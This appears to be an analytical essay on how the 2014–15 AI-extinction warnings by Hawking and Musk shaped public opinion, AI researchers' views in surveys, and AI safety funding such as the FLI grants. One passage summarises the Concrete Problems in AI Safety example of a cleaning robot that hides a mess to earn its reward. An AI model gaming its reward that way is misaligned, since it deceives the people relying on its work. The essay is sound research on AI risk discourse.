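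Most Americans do not want AI to stop, although 64% thought in October 2026 that it was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that the public would slow AI down without halting it, and that people hope for scientific advances but fear for their jobs.

Jobs are the main worry about AI in Britain too. Seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects in May 2026, and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). The Office for National Statistics (2026) found that the share of adults who call employment an important issue facing the country rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026. AI may have contributed, but a weak labour market would have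 the same effect. The cost of living, the health service and the economy have been the issues people named most often since 2022.

### AI in the midterm elections of November 2026

The American elections of 3 November 2026 came five weeks after Quinnipiac's 73%, so they are a fair test of how much that concern influenced voters. Few seem to have based their vote on it. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy. The rest were divided among all other issues, including AI.

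AI featured in the campaign mostly as an everyday problem. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* describes candidates of both parties talking about lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Voters responded most visibly to the last of these. Big majorities opposed building data centres in their own communities, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the local ballot measures about them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). The newsletter Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that AI decided few votes outside such local contests.

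Exit polls cannot fully separate voters' motives, because someone who opposes a data centre over water bills may also fear that AI will cause human extinction. But candidates have a strong incentive to find out what moves voters, and they campaigned on bills, jobs and children. This is consistent with the message tests, in which extinction came last.

### What the rise in concern can be credited to

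Worry about extinction from AI has risen since 2015, at least in the United States. In Monmouth's two polls, which used the same wording, the share of respondents who were worried rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who were very worried rose from 16% to 25%. Sampling error would rarely produce changes this large. Possible explanations are the early warnings, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the 2023 statements in which AI researchers and executives warned of extinction, and people's own experience of AI.

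The British polling on causes of extinction is the most useful evidence on timing. The share of respondents choosing AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% by the middle of 2023. If Hawking and Musk had gradually changed people's minds, the change should have shown between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT and the 2023 statements both came between the last two polls, so their effects can't be separated using this data.

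Monmouth conducted its second poll in late January 2023, when 60% of people had already heard of ChatGPT but four months before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. The statement therefore couldn't have caused the rise in worry to 55%. ChatGPT is the obvious possible cause, though eight years passed between the two polls and part of the increase could have come earlier. People who had heard a lot about AI were again no more worried than the rest, which is evidence against a simple explanation based on news coverage.

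One British result suggests a slower change. In 2016, only 27% thought the government should make plans for threats from robots and AI. This rose to about 44% by 2022, before ChatGPT, and to 64% in 2023. The pandemic had presumably made people keener on planning in general, but YouGov found that support had grown more for AI than for any other threat on its list. This is the best evidence that the early warnings had a lasting effect on the public, but it is weak because AlphaGo, voice assistants and self-driving cars were also in the news during those years.

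The effect of personal experience is harder to assess. Europeans who had used robots liked them better, but Americans' views of AI became more negative while they were using it more, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026. Using a chatbot at work could easily make someone fear losing their job, but it is less obvious why it would make them fear extinction, except by making powerful AI seem real.

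Politics has recently become another factor. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44% (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). Memories of Hawking's warnings would not explain why concern rose only among liberals.

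The warnings of 2014 and 2015 therefore account for very little of the increase since 2015. They could have contributed more to the 44% whom Monmouth found worried in the spring of 2015, but nobody had asked those people a year earlier, and many of them had probably been worried already after three decades of *Terminator* films.

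## How AI researchers responded

AI safety needed support from AI researchers more than from the public, because only researchers could do the technical work, and journalists and funders would ask them whether the danger was real. Several well-known researchers responded to Hawking and Musk within weeks. Reporters tended to present them as one camp of sceptics, but some thought the warnings were wrong, some thought the danger was too distant to bother with, and some mostly disliked the way Musk talked.

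### What the critics objected to

Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published an essay about a week after Hawking's BBC interview. UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a post by his department at the University of Washington, excerpts the essay. Etzioni argued that the claim confuses intelligence with autonomy. In his view, a clever program would no more start pursuing its own purposes than a calculator would start making its own calculations. He also objected to the timescale, since no program could yet pass a fourth-grade science test. He worried that "fear mongering" would lead people to constrain a technology that could save lives.

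Two years later, Etzioni had largely dropped his objection to the claim. In Scientific American's October 2016 interview *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he agreed that AI could absolutely spell doom for humanity over a thousand years. He now objected that such talk distracted people from AI's effects on jobs and weapons. He also acknowledged that Hawking, Musk and Gates always said a catastrophe "could" happen or would come "eventually", and thought these qualifiers had later been dropped.

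Etzioni was much harsher about Musk's manner. Carmichael, in *Why the Artificial Intelligence Community Doesn't Like Elon Musk*, quotes him calling Musk "irresponsible, disingenuous" and objecting to religious imagery from a man who was building self-driving cars. Etzioni disliked the subject's most famous advocate but took the subject seriously. In the same article he praises Bostrom's research centre and calls malevolent AI a reasonable thing to think about over 50 or 100 years. He also said he had never heard anybody say anything good about Musk. That is hearsay, but he wasn't the only researcher irritated with Musk. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos told Wired in July 2017 that many of his colleagues had tried to "educate" Musk, according to *the fearless side of the great debate* (2017).

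Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most quoted comparison in 2015, when he likened the fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He was objecting to the timescale, since Mars might fill up one day but nobody has landed there yet. He also objected to the claim itself, as he understood it. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him saying that most people he talked to did not think AI was on the path to sentience and consciousness. This addressed the danger as films portray it, but Bostrom and Russell had never argued that AI was on that path. They worry about a system that pursues a badly chosen goal very competently, whether or not it feels anything.

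Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought people were mistaking progress on narrow tasks for progress towards a machine with intentions of its own. So he objected mostly to the timescale. The word "malevolent" again describes Musk's demon better than Bostrom's paperclip maker.

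Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, called these questions so distant that people could write science fiction about them. He also cared about how people talked about AI. In 2013, before Musk spoke of demons, LeCun posted that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades", meaning the periods when disappointed funders withdrew their money. Someone who remembers those periods will dislike predictions of doom as much as predictions of paradise, because both overstate what the programs can do. Yet when asked to clarify his position, LeCun said that even a very unlikely and very distant AI uprising was worth thinking about. He wanted ethics panels like those biologists had before genetic engineering was widely used.

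The rudest response came from a think tank outside the field, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which is based in Washington and promotes new technology. In January 2016 it gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who talked of an AI apocalypse, and singled out Musk and Hawking. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, objected to the manner of the warnings and their likely consequences. He wanted AI development to speed up, and thought that raising fears would slow it down. The award is evidence only of what one pro-innovation lobby thought, though it is sometimes cited as a sign of AI scientists' views.

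The most common objection was to the timescale, and it was a fair response to some of what Musk said. In a comment that soon disappeared from the website Edge, he wrote in November 2014 that something seriously dangerous was five to ten years away, though by January he was writing on Reddit that the timeframe was "not immediate". The objection looks weaker now in one respect. Etzioni complained in 2016 that no program could read a chapter of a book and answer questions about it, which any chatbot can now do. But researchers in 2014 had to judge by the programs they had.

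### Concerned researchers and the middle ground

Critics found Stuart Russell the hardest person to dismiss because many of them taught from his textbook. He had begun speaking about the danger in 2013, before any of the famous warnings. Even so, some people in deep learning dismissed him as a representative of an older kind of AI that their own methods were replacing.

In May 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander tried to show that Russell was not alone. His Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered the Marginal Revolution article and others like it, which he thought kept quoting the same few sceptics. As Krakovna reported at the time, he included only professors with many highly cited papers and respected scientists at big companies, and only if they had made several strong statements about extreme risk or a near-term "singularity". He found ten living researchers who qualified,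 including Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning, the method of training a program through rewards.

The list refutes the idea that no real AI researcher was worried, but it doesn't show how many were, because Alexander went looking for people who agreed. It is also poor evidence that the warnings persuaded anyone, because most of the people on it had held their views for years. The roboticist Andrew Davison dated his own to 2006, and David McAllester had chaired a session on long-term control for the AAAI panel of 2008–09. One item does suggest that some views were changing. Russell wrote that senior people who had never publicly shown concern were privately coming to think that the field must take the issue very seriously. But he was hardly neutral, and he didn't name them.

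Alexander also concluded that the two camps wanted nearly the same thing. Both the sceptics and the "believers" thought that a few bright people should start working on the problem, but that nobody should panic or ban AI research. He may have overstated the agreement, since he admitted that people still disagreed about whether there would be time to prepare once machines approached human ability.

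Thomas Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, and Eric Horvitz, a former president, set out this middle position more formally in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, published in the computing profession's main magazine in October 2015. The article covered several kinds of risk, including programming errors, cyberattacks and machines that carry out an instruction too literally. Dietterich and Horvitz judged the risk of losing control to a superintelligent machine to be small and distant. They wanted computer scientists to keep investigating it, but to put most of their effort into the nearer problems. They accepted that the underlying question was legitimate, but objected to the timescale assumed in the public debate and the weight given to this risk.

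Horvitz had also set up the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford, which is meant to report on AI's effects every few years for a century. Its first panel, led by Peter Stone and including Brooks and Etzioni, reported in September 2016. The panel, which looked ahead only to 2030, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and contrasted this with the more fantastic predictions in the press. Its members also feared that public suspicion could drive AI research underground and hinder work on making AI safe. This is the most useful argument against alarm because it appeals to people who want AI safety to succeed.

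### A survey from before the warnings

Surveys reach researchers who don't tend to make public statements. The most valuable one for judging the warnings is the oldest, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), because its answers were collected between November 2012 and mid-2013, more than a year before Musk's remark at MIT.

They asked people to suppose that machines could one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Each person then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table shows the average probability given to each of the two bad outcomes.

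| Group | Invited | Answered | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on human-level AI | 111 | 72 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | about 250 | 26 | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 13% | 8% |
| Everyone | 549 | 170 | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom's summary gives an overall chance of about one in three that things turn out badly. That figure depends heavily on who was surveyed. Two thirds of the responses came from conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, and the most-cited authors put the total chance at 21%. Still, those authors gave an existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%, which is higher than one would expect from researchers who considered the whole idea science fiction.

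Those 29 people may not have been typical, since 71 of their peers did not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, refused on principle and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not answered, and got three more replies. Those three gave no sign that people who didn't reply expected human-level AI later than those who did, but they are too few to show much.

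They also cited a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI pioneer Donald Michie described in 1973. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines called it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Researchers were therefore already divided on the subject some forty years before Hawking raised it.

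### How an answer about timing became an answer about danger

In March 2016 the AAAI sent a one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for their long and significant records in AI. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" (AI Impacts, *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 2019). Eighty fellows (41%) answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

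Etzioni published the result that September in an article called *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. To reach that conclusion, he added the "more than 25 years" answers to the "never" answers, which gives 92.5%. He then described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and treated something beyond the horizon as no threat.

Etzioni asked fellows when they expected superintelligence, but not whether they thought it would be dangerous. A fellow who expected it in 2060 and saw an even chance of disaster would have chosen "in more than 25 years", and so would one who expected it in 2060 and was sure it would be wonderful. Only "never" ruled out a threat from superintelligence, and just 20 people chose it.

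Russell was one of the fellows who had ticked "more than 25 years", so he was counted among the experts who saw no threat. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine, MIT Technology Review. They pointed out that the same data would support the headline that 75% of experts consider superintelligent AI inevitable. They added that Bostrom had asked about danger, and that more than half of the most-cited authors who answered him had given bad outcomes a probability of at least 15%. They also noted that Bostrom thought human-level AI would probably take longer than his respondents did. Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of MIRI, had made the same point in December 2014 in the World Economic Forum article. He wanted research to start early because he expected it to take several decades, much as people work on climate change long before its worst effects.

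Dafoe and Russell are right about the logic, but Etzioni's inference was less silly than they made it look, because many researchers do feel they can ignore distant problems. It would have been reasonable to guess from his data that experts don't consider superintelligent AI a priority, and later surveys support that guess.

Etzioni blamed Bostrom's book for the news coverage and quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni apologised for this in November, and Bostrom accepted. The exchange shows that by 2016 at least one senior researcher, and a prominent critic willing to repeat the comparison, were treating a scholar with the kind of hostility that Musk attracted.

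### What machine-learning researchers thought in 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran a much better survey at almost the same time, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 people who had presented papers at the two leading machine-learning conferences of 2015, and 352 of them (21%) took part between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The invitation did not mention the subject, so strong feelings about AI risk should have had less influence on who opened it. Each participant got a random selection of the questions.

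Some of the researchers read Russell's short summary of why very capable AI might be dangerous. He wrote that the concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions in pursuit of goals that may not match human values, much as Bostrom had argued. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) has the full wording of the questions that followed.

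When asked "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?", 11% of respondents said it was not a real problem and 19% said it was not an important one. Another 31% considered it moderately important, 34% very important, and 5% among the most important in the field. Seven in ten therefore considered the problem at least moderately important about nineteen months after Musk's demon comparison.

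Researchers were much less keen to do anything about the danger. When Grace and colleagues asked how valuable it was to work on this problem today compared with other problems in AI, 22% said much less valuable and 41% said less valuable. Only about 8% thought it more valuable. The blog Slate Star Codex took the two results together to mean that researchers found the danger plausible but saw little point in working on it yet. This is the same timescale objection that a handful of famous researchers had raised, now coming from a few hundred ordinary ones.

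Nearly half (48%) of the researchers surveyed wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and about 11% wanted a lower one. The definition of safety research included making machine-learning programs easier to understand and studying policies to spread AI's benefits, so respondents could support it without worrying about human extinction. The median probability they gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%.

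In a less-noticed question, the team asked to what extent people's concerns about AI came from misunderstanding AI research, and what the main misunderstandings were. Of the 74 people who described one, only seven blamed fiction and five blamed poor reporting. The more common complaints were that people overrated current AI or underestimated the distance to human-level AI, which received 32 mentions between them (one answer could count more than once). If Musk's imagery had been what irritated researchers most, it should have come up more often in these open-ended answers.

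### Later surveys

Opinion did not change much in the next few years. Another team surveyed machine-learning researchers in late 2019, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that people contacted for the first time held views on advanced AI similar to the 2016 group's. They gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2060 and were optimistic about its effects.

AI Impacts, the organisation behind the 2016 survey, repeated it in 2022 and then on a much larger scale in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 answers from 2,778 of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited, or about one in seven. Some participants estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%. The average, which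 Kestin and Soares also cite, was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Other participants answered a version about losing control of AI, or one limited to the next 100 years.

The median for the worst outcome was about the same in 2023 as in 2016, but support for safety research rose. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that about 70% of respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, up from 48% in 2016. AI Impacts had already found nearly 70% in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT. The increase is hard to credit to Hawking and Musk, because the 2016 survey also came after their warnings.

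The newest results are harder to compare. As part of the experiment with four texts, Field surveyed 111 experts and found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", where AGI means AI that is better at science and engineering than the best humans. So some experts in the 2020s still accepted the problem but thought it could wait. About one in eleven participants worked on AI safety, but 63% of all participants had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it, though Bostrom's book had explained it a decade earlier.

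In late 2025, a team surveyed 272 international experts in three rounds about 24 kinds of AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business went on as usual. But the team counted either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is a far lower bar than extinction, and the experts were not a sample of machine-learning authors. AI Impacts repeated its own survey in 2024 and wrote in its *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were coming soon.

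### The people who declined

All these surveys are weakened by the fact that people who think the subject is nonsense have little reason to answer questions about it. Dreyfus refused in 2012 or 2013. Dietterich, who had taken the risks seriously enough to write about them in 2015, declined the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required him to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. The Dutch researcher Tim van Erven took part and regretted it. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask.

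Grace and her colleagues compared the researchers who answered the 2016 survey with those who didn't. The two groups differed little by region, but the non-respondents had more citations on average (4,528 against 2,741) and more years in the field (11.1 against 8.6). The survey therefore somewhat underrepresents senior, highly cited researchers, the sort journalists were quoting against Musk. The comparison can't show what the non-respondents thought about extinction.

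In early 2016, staff of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation considering a large programme on AI risk, asked to speak confidentially with 35 AI and machine-learning researchers they didn't already know well. They made a particular effort to find sceptics. When Karnofsky described the result in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they had held 25 conversations, about three quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies.

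Only a couple of the people Open Philanthropy's staff spoke to were highly sceptical, fewer than the staff had expected. Most had not spent much time on the question, and those with a view generally supported what Open Philanthropy wanted to do. But a few high-profile researchers whom the staff suspected of being highly sceptical had declined to talk.

Even if all ten people who had not spoken were strong sceptics, they and the two strong sceptics who had spoken would make up only 12 of the 35, or about a third, of a group chosen partly to include such sceptics. Politeness is a bigger worry than the missing conversations, because researchers may not want to tell the staff of a foundation with a lot of money to give away that their idea is foolish. Karnofsky judged the cause only slightly more favourably after these talks, which seems about right.

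### What researchers did

What researchers did is better evidence than what they said, because acting takes more commitment. When the Future of Life Institute invited applications for research grants in early 2015, mostly with Musk's money, it received close to 300. Karnofsky, whose organisation added funds, writes that many strong academics applied. Researchers readily apply for grants, and a project on verifying software could qualify without mentioning superintelligence. Still, the willingness of respectable academics to apply to a fund that everybody associated with Musk suggests that he had not made the subject disreputable.

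Karnofsky still thought in 2016 that the culture and institutions of AI research gave people little incentive to work on such risks. In June, a few weeks after he wrote this, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, mainly from Google and OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which began to change that. The paper sets out five problems that machine-learning researchers could start on at once. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to (negative side effects), or cover up a mess instead of removing it because its reward depends on seeing no mess (reward hacking). The other problems are how to supervise a system when human feedback is limited, how to let it explore without doing anything disastrous, and how to keep it reliable in surroundings that differ from those it trained in.

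These problems closely resemble Bostrom's. A robot that hides dirt to earn its reward has the same defect as a superintelligence that follows its instructions to the letter and ruins everything else. Amodei and his colleagues still distanced themselves from the alarm, writing in their introduction that public discussion had dwelt on extreme scenarios and that a productive discussion of accidents didn't require them. Their paper suggests that safety had become acceptable in machine learning, but in a form that left out human extinction. The open letter had taken the same approach eighteen months earlier.

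Even Etzioni was by then doing something like safety work. In the Scientific American interview he called on researchers to build "AI guardians", programs that would check whether other AI programs behaved legally and ethically. He had been interested in such things since at least 1994, when he and Daniel Weld published a call for software agents that would avoid harming people. He also grudgingly gave the alarm some credit. Google, Facebook and other companies had just formed a partnership to agree on good practice in AI research. He thought the partnership was a very good idea and believed it was a response to fears that AI would take over the world.

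The warnings certainly provoked opposition, but the critics seem to have held most of their views already. LeCun was complaining about hype in 2013, and Brooks and Ng would presumably have thought human-level AI was far off whatever Musk said. The warnings led reporters to ask them for their opinions. This produced a public record of eminent people ridiculing the subject, which must have discouraged some students from going into it, though nobody has counted them. Karnofsky feared a slower kind of damage, in which exaggerated stories lead to calls for regulation and researchers who oppose regulation turn against any discussion of risk. The Luddite Award and Etzioni's essay suggest that the fear of regulation was real, but the 2016 survey suggests that it had not turned most researchers against the argument about risk.

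There is only limited evidence that the warnings made AI safety easier for researchers to discuss. By 2016 a researcher who mentioned it at a conference was more likely to meet polite indifference than mockery. In June 2017 AI Impacts described a recent perception that AI risk had become a mainstream concern among AI researchers. But nobody asked comparable researchers the same question before and after the warnings, and in 2013 the most-cited authors already put the chance of catastrophe at 8% on average. Some companies also acted early. DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of selling to Google in January 2014, months before Hawking's article. The warnings' clearest effect on researchers came through Musk's grants, which paid people to work on AI safety whatever they thought of him.

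Bostrom, who gained as much from the publicity as anyone, thought alarm was useful only up to a point. He told Carmichael that somebody has to identify the problem to attract money and talent, but that after that "the alarm is counterproductive", because it risks alienating the people who will have to build the safety techniques. By that standard, Musk's October 2014 remark is easier to defend than his later ones, since very few AI researchers were working on safety when he made it.

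## What was spent on AI safety before and after

Bostrom defended early alarm by arguing that it attracts money and talent. Spending on AI safety nearly quadrupled between 2014 and 2016, and almost half of the increase came through a grant programme that Musk mostly paid for. Whether this counts as a success for the warnings depends on why Musk gave the money.

### From two institutes to fifty organisations

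The best figures for these years come from Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017). Farquhar estimated that the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. FHI and MIRI accounted for all of the 2014 spending. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme. The table groups the budgets behind these totals by type of organisation.

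| Spending in millions of dollars | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 0.80 | 0.93 | 2.85 | 4.7 |
| Non-profit | 0.95 | 1.65 | 2.09 | 3.3 |
| Industry | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.1 |
| Farquhar's total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 10.5 |

The 2016 budgets add up to slightly less than the total because of rounding. The 2017 budgets add up to only $10.1 million, but Farquhar called that year's figures a very loose guess.

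Farquhar counted organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. If an organisation also had other interests, he estimated what share of its work qualified. He left out near-term AI policy, and computer scientists who worked on verification or transparency for other reasons. He tried to count money in the year the work happened, which could be long after a donor announced the gift.

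The company figures are the weakest. Farquhar talked to researchers about how much of their time they spent on safety, then assumed that each full-time person cost a company about $300,000 a year. DeepMind's $1 million for 2016 therefore represents three or four people, most of whom joined at the end of the year. He also estimated that OpenAI spent $150,000 in 2015, although it was founded only that December. Spending probably grew faster than research did, because several researchers moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI. Farquhar warns that such a move could raise a person's cost in his model about tenfold without making them more productive.

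A bigger problem for judging the warnings is that the spending figures start in 2014. FHI and MIRI had presumably settled most of that year's budgets before Hawking's article appeared in May, so $1.75 million is a fair measure of spending before the warnings. But with only one year of figures from before the warnings, we can't tell whether the field grew faster after them. FHI's earlier hires suggest that it was already growing.

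### The grant programme

Musk promised the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million on 15 January 2015, ten days after the Puerto Rico conference ended. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and of FLI, had paid for the whole conference, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). FLI then invited proposals for a first round of about $6 million and kept the other $4 million for whichever areas proved most promising.

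Nearly 300 researchers and groups applied for FLI's grants, asking for $105 million in total, more than seventeen times the money available. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which had named AI risk a priority that March, read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei's help. They thought FLI would have to reject a number of promising proposals for lack of money. In May they promised at least $1 million, and after sitting in on the review panel in late June they settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest.

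Musk had also required FLI to spread his money evenly over three years, at $2 million a year, which made it hard to use. Applicants could ask for one, two or three years of support, usually in equal yearly amounts, and shorter projects used none of the money set aside for later years. FLI could therefore spend the full $6 million only if every project lasted three years. Open Philanthropy's contribution let FLI fund shorter projects as well, and many applicants agreed to spread their work over more years.

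FLI announced 37 winners on 1 July. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI strategy. The other 36 averaged about $145,000, and the smallest was $20,000. Russell received $342,727 for work on how machines might learn human values, and MIRI received $250,000. Dietterich of the AAAI received $200,000 to study how a program can detect unfamiliar situations, and Etzioni's former co-author Daniel Weld received the same amount. Bostrom's centre and MIRI together received about a quarter of the money, so most of it went to people outside the two institutes that had made up the field in 2014.

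The Future of Life Institute's reported totals for its 2015 AI safety grants differ. Its annual report gives $7.1 million, but the grants listed there add up to $6.70 million. A later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. Some awards may have changed after the panel recommended them.

The programme had weaknesses too. FLI advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and it capped university overheads at 15%. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing because so little money was hardly worth the paperwork. Those applicants stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected this was partly why the winners included so little deep learning, the kind of AI whose progress had made people worry.

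### Whether Musk needed the headlines

Musk explained the gift at the time by pointing to "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" and adding that he agreed with them (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). In July, FLI likewise said that the wide agreement among the open letter's signatories had moved Musk to fund the programme (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). On this account, the money came from the sober letter rather than the dramatic warnings.

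The account is convenient for FLI, which had organised the letter and wanted AI researchers to apply. It can't be the whole explanation, because after his remark at MIT Musk hardly needed computer scientists to tell him safety was important. More plausibly, the letter and the conference convinced him that respectable researchers would do something useful with his money. In Witte's terms, the letter added response efficacy to a threat he already perceived.

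Musk's sense of threat does not seem to have come from the headlines. Bostrom's views influenced him, according to Fortune (2020), and he had private ties to the field. When CSER (2015), the Cambridge risk centre that Tallinn had co-founded, announced Musk's gift to another of Tallinn's institutes, it described Musk as one of its own advisers. He could therefore have learned about the other institute without press coverage.

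If Hawking had not warned about AI on the BBC and Musk had not compared it to summoning a demon, Musk would probably still have gone to Puerto Rico and might well have made the same gift. But without the conference and the letter, he would have had no programme to fund. The public warnings could still have mattered in smaller ways. Musk would have looked inconsistent if he had called AI so dangerous and then done nothing about it, and the publicity may have helped FLI fill its guest list. Both effects are guesses, and both are hard to measure.

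The institutions involved gave different amounts of credit to the warnings and to Bostrom's book. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) links FHI's growth to Bostrom's bestseller and mentions that Musk and Gates had endorsed it. Bostrom said that there had been a lot of discussion about AI's future, but that Musk had decided to act. FLI used the warnings in its July announcement but also distanced itself from them. Kumar cites the concerns of Gates, Musk and Hawking as the background to the programme, then quotes Tegmark's complaint that the *Terminator* scenario distracts from the real issues.

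### How much of the growth the grants explain

Spending doubled from $3.28 million in 2015 to $6.56 million in 2016. Farquhar says the FLI grants triggered growth in smaller technical projects that year, but he does not say how much of the overall rise they account for. That depends on how much of the grant money grantees spent in 2016. He assumed that they had spent nothing in 2015 and would spend 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later.

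Applying this schedule to the full $7 million gives about $2.6 million for 2016, or 79% of the rise. A narrower estimate uses only Farquhar's figure for technical research at universities, $1.22 million, which is 37% of the rise. This percentage is unrelated to the 37% in his schedule or the 37 projects.

The two results differ by nearly $1.4 million because the narrower one excludes many grants. The Oxford and Cambridge centre accounts for about $0.55 million of the gap, since Farquhar classed it as strategy. Grants to non-profits such as MIRI, and to academics working on ethics, strategy or outreach, account for about another $0.6 million. Most of the rest is money missing from his estimates, which omit three grants (on regulating autonomous systems, autonomous weapons and the future of work), presumably because these had little to do with superintelligence. The grants also totalled $6.7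 million, not $7 million.

Adding up the grants one by one in Farquhar's own budgets avoids both problems.

| Way of counting | Extra grant spending in 2016 | Share of the $3.28 million rise |
|---|---|---|
| 37% of the announced $7 million | $2.6 million | 79% |
| 37% of the $6.7 million that FLI itemised | $2.5 million | 76% |
| Farquhar's budgets, grant by grant | $2.2 million | 66% |
| Technical research at universities only | $1.2 million | 37% |

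The third row is the best estimate, so the programme accounts for about two thirds of the growth in 2016, companies for just over a quarter, and a few new centres and projects for the remainder. Musk supplied roughly five sixths of the programme's money and Open Philanthropy the rest, so Musk accounts for about 55% of the growth.

Spending rose by $1.53 million in 2015, but only $0.13 million of that came from the programme, for the new Oxford and Cambridge centre. MIRI's larger budget accounted for $0.7 million and the companies for another $0.7 million. MIRI relied on donations, so any effect of publicity on ordinary donors might show up in its growth, but a budget total doesn't show why people gave. DeepMind's early demand for an ethics board suggests that the companies had their own reasons to be interested.

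The contrast between the two years is partly due to an accounting choice, though. FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, of which 89%, about $2.6 million, went out as first instalments of the grants. That is almost exactly 37% of $7 million, so Farquhar seems to have counted these instalments a year later to allow for the months universities take to process the money. If they are counted in the year FLI paid them, the jump comes in 2015 instead, and the programme accounts for about two thirds of that year's growth.

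The answer is probably somewhere in between. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) describes a plan to use a $49,310 grant between September 2015 and September 2016, so some grantees were at work before the end of 2015. The choice affects the date of the increase much more than its cause.

Some of the increase may not have been new research. Farquhar's definition excluded computer scientists who worked on software verification for reasons unrelated to AI safety, but included the same sort of work once FLI funded it. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the winning projects would have been funded elsewhere, but doubted that most would have. The figures therefore overstate how much extra research Musk's gift paid for, though nobody has measured by how much.

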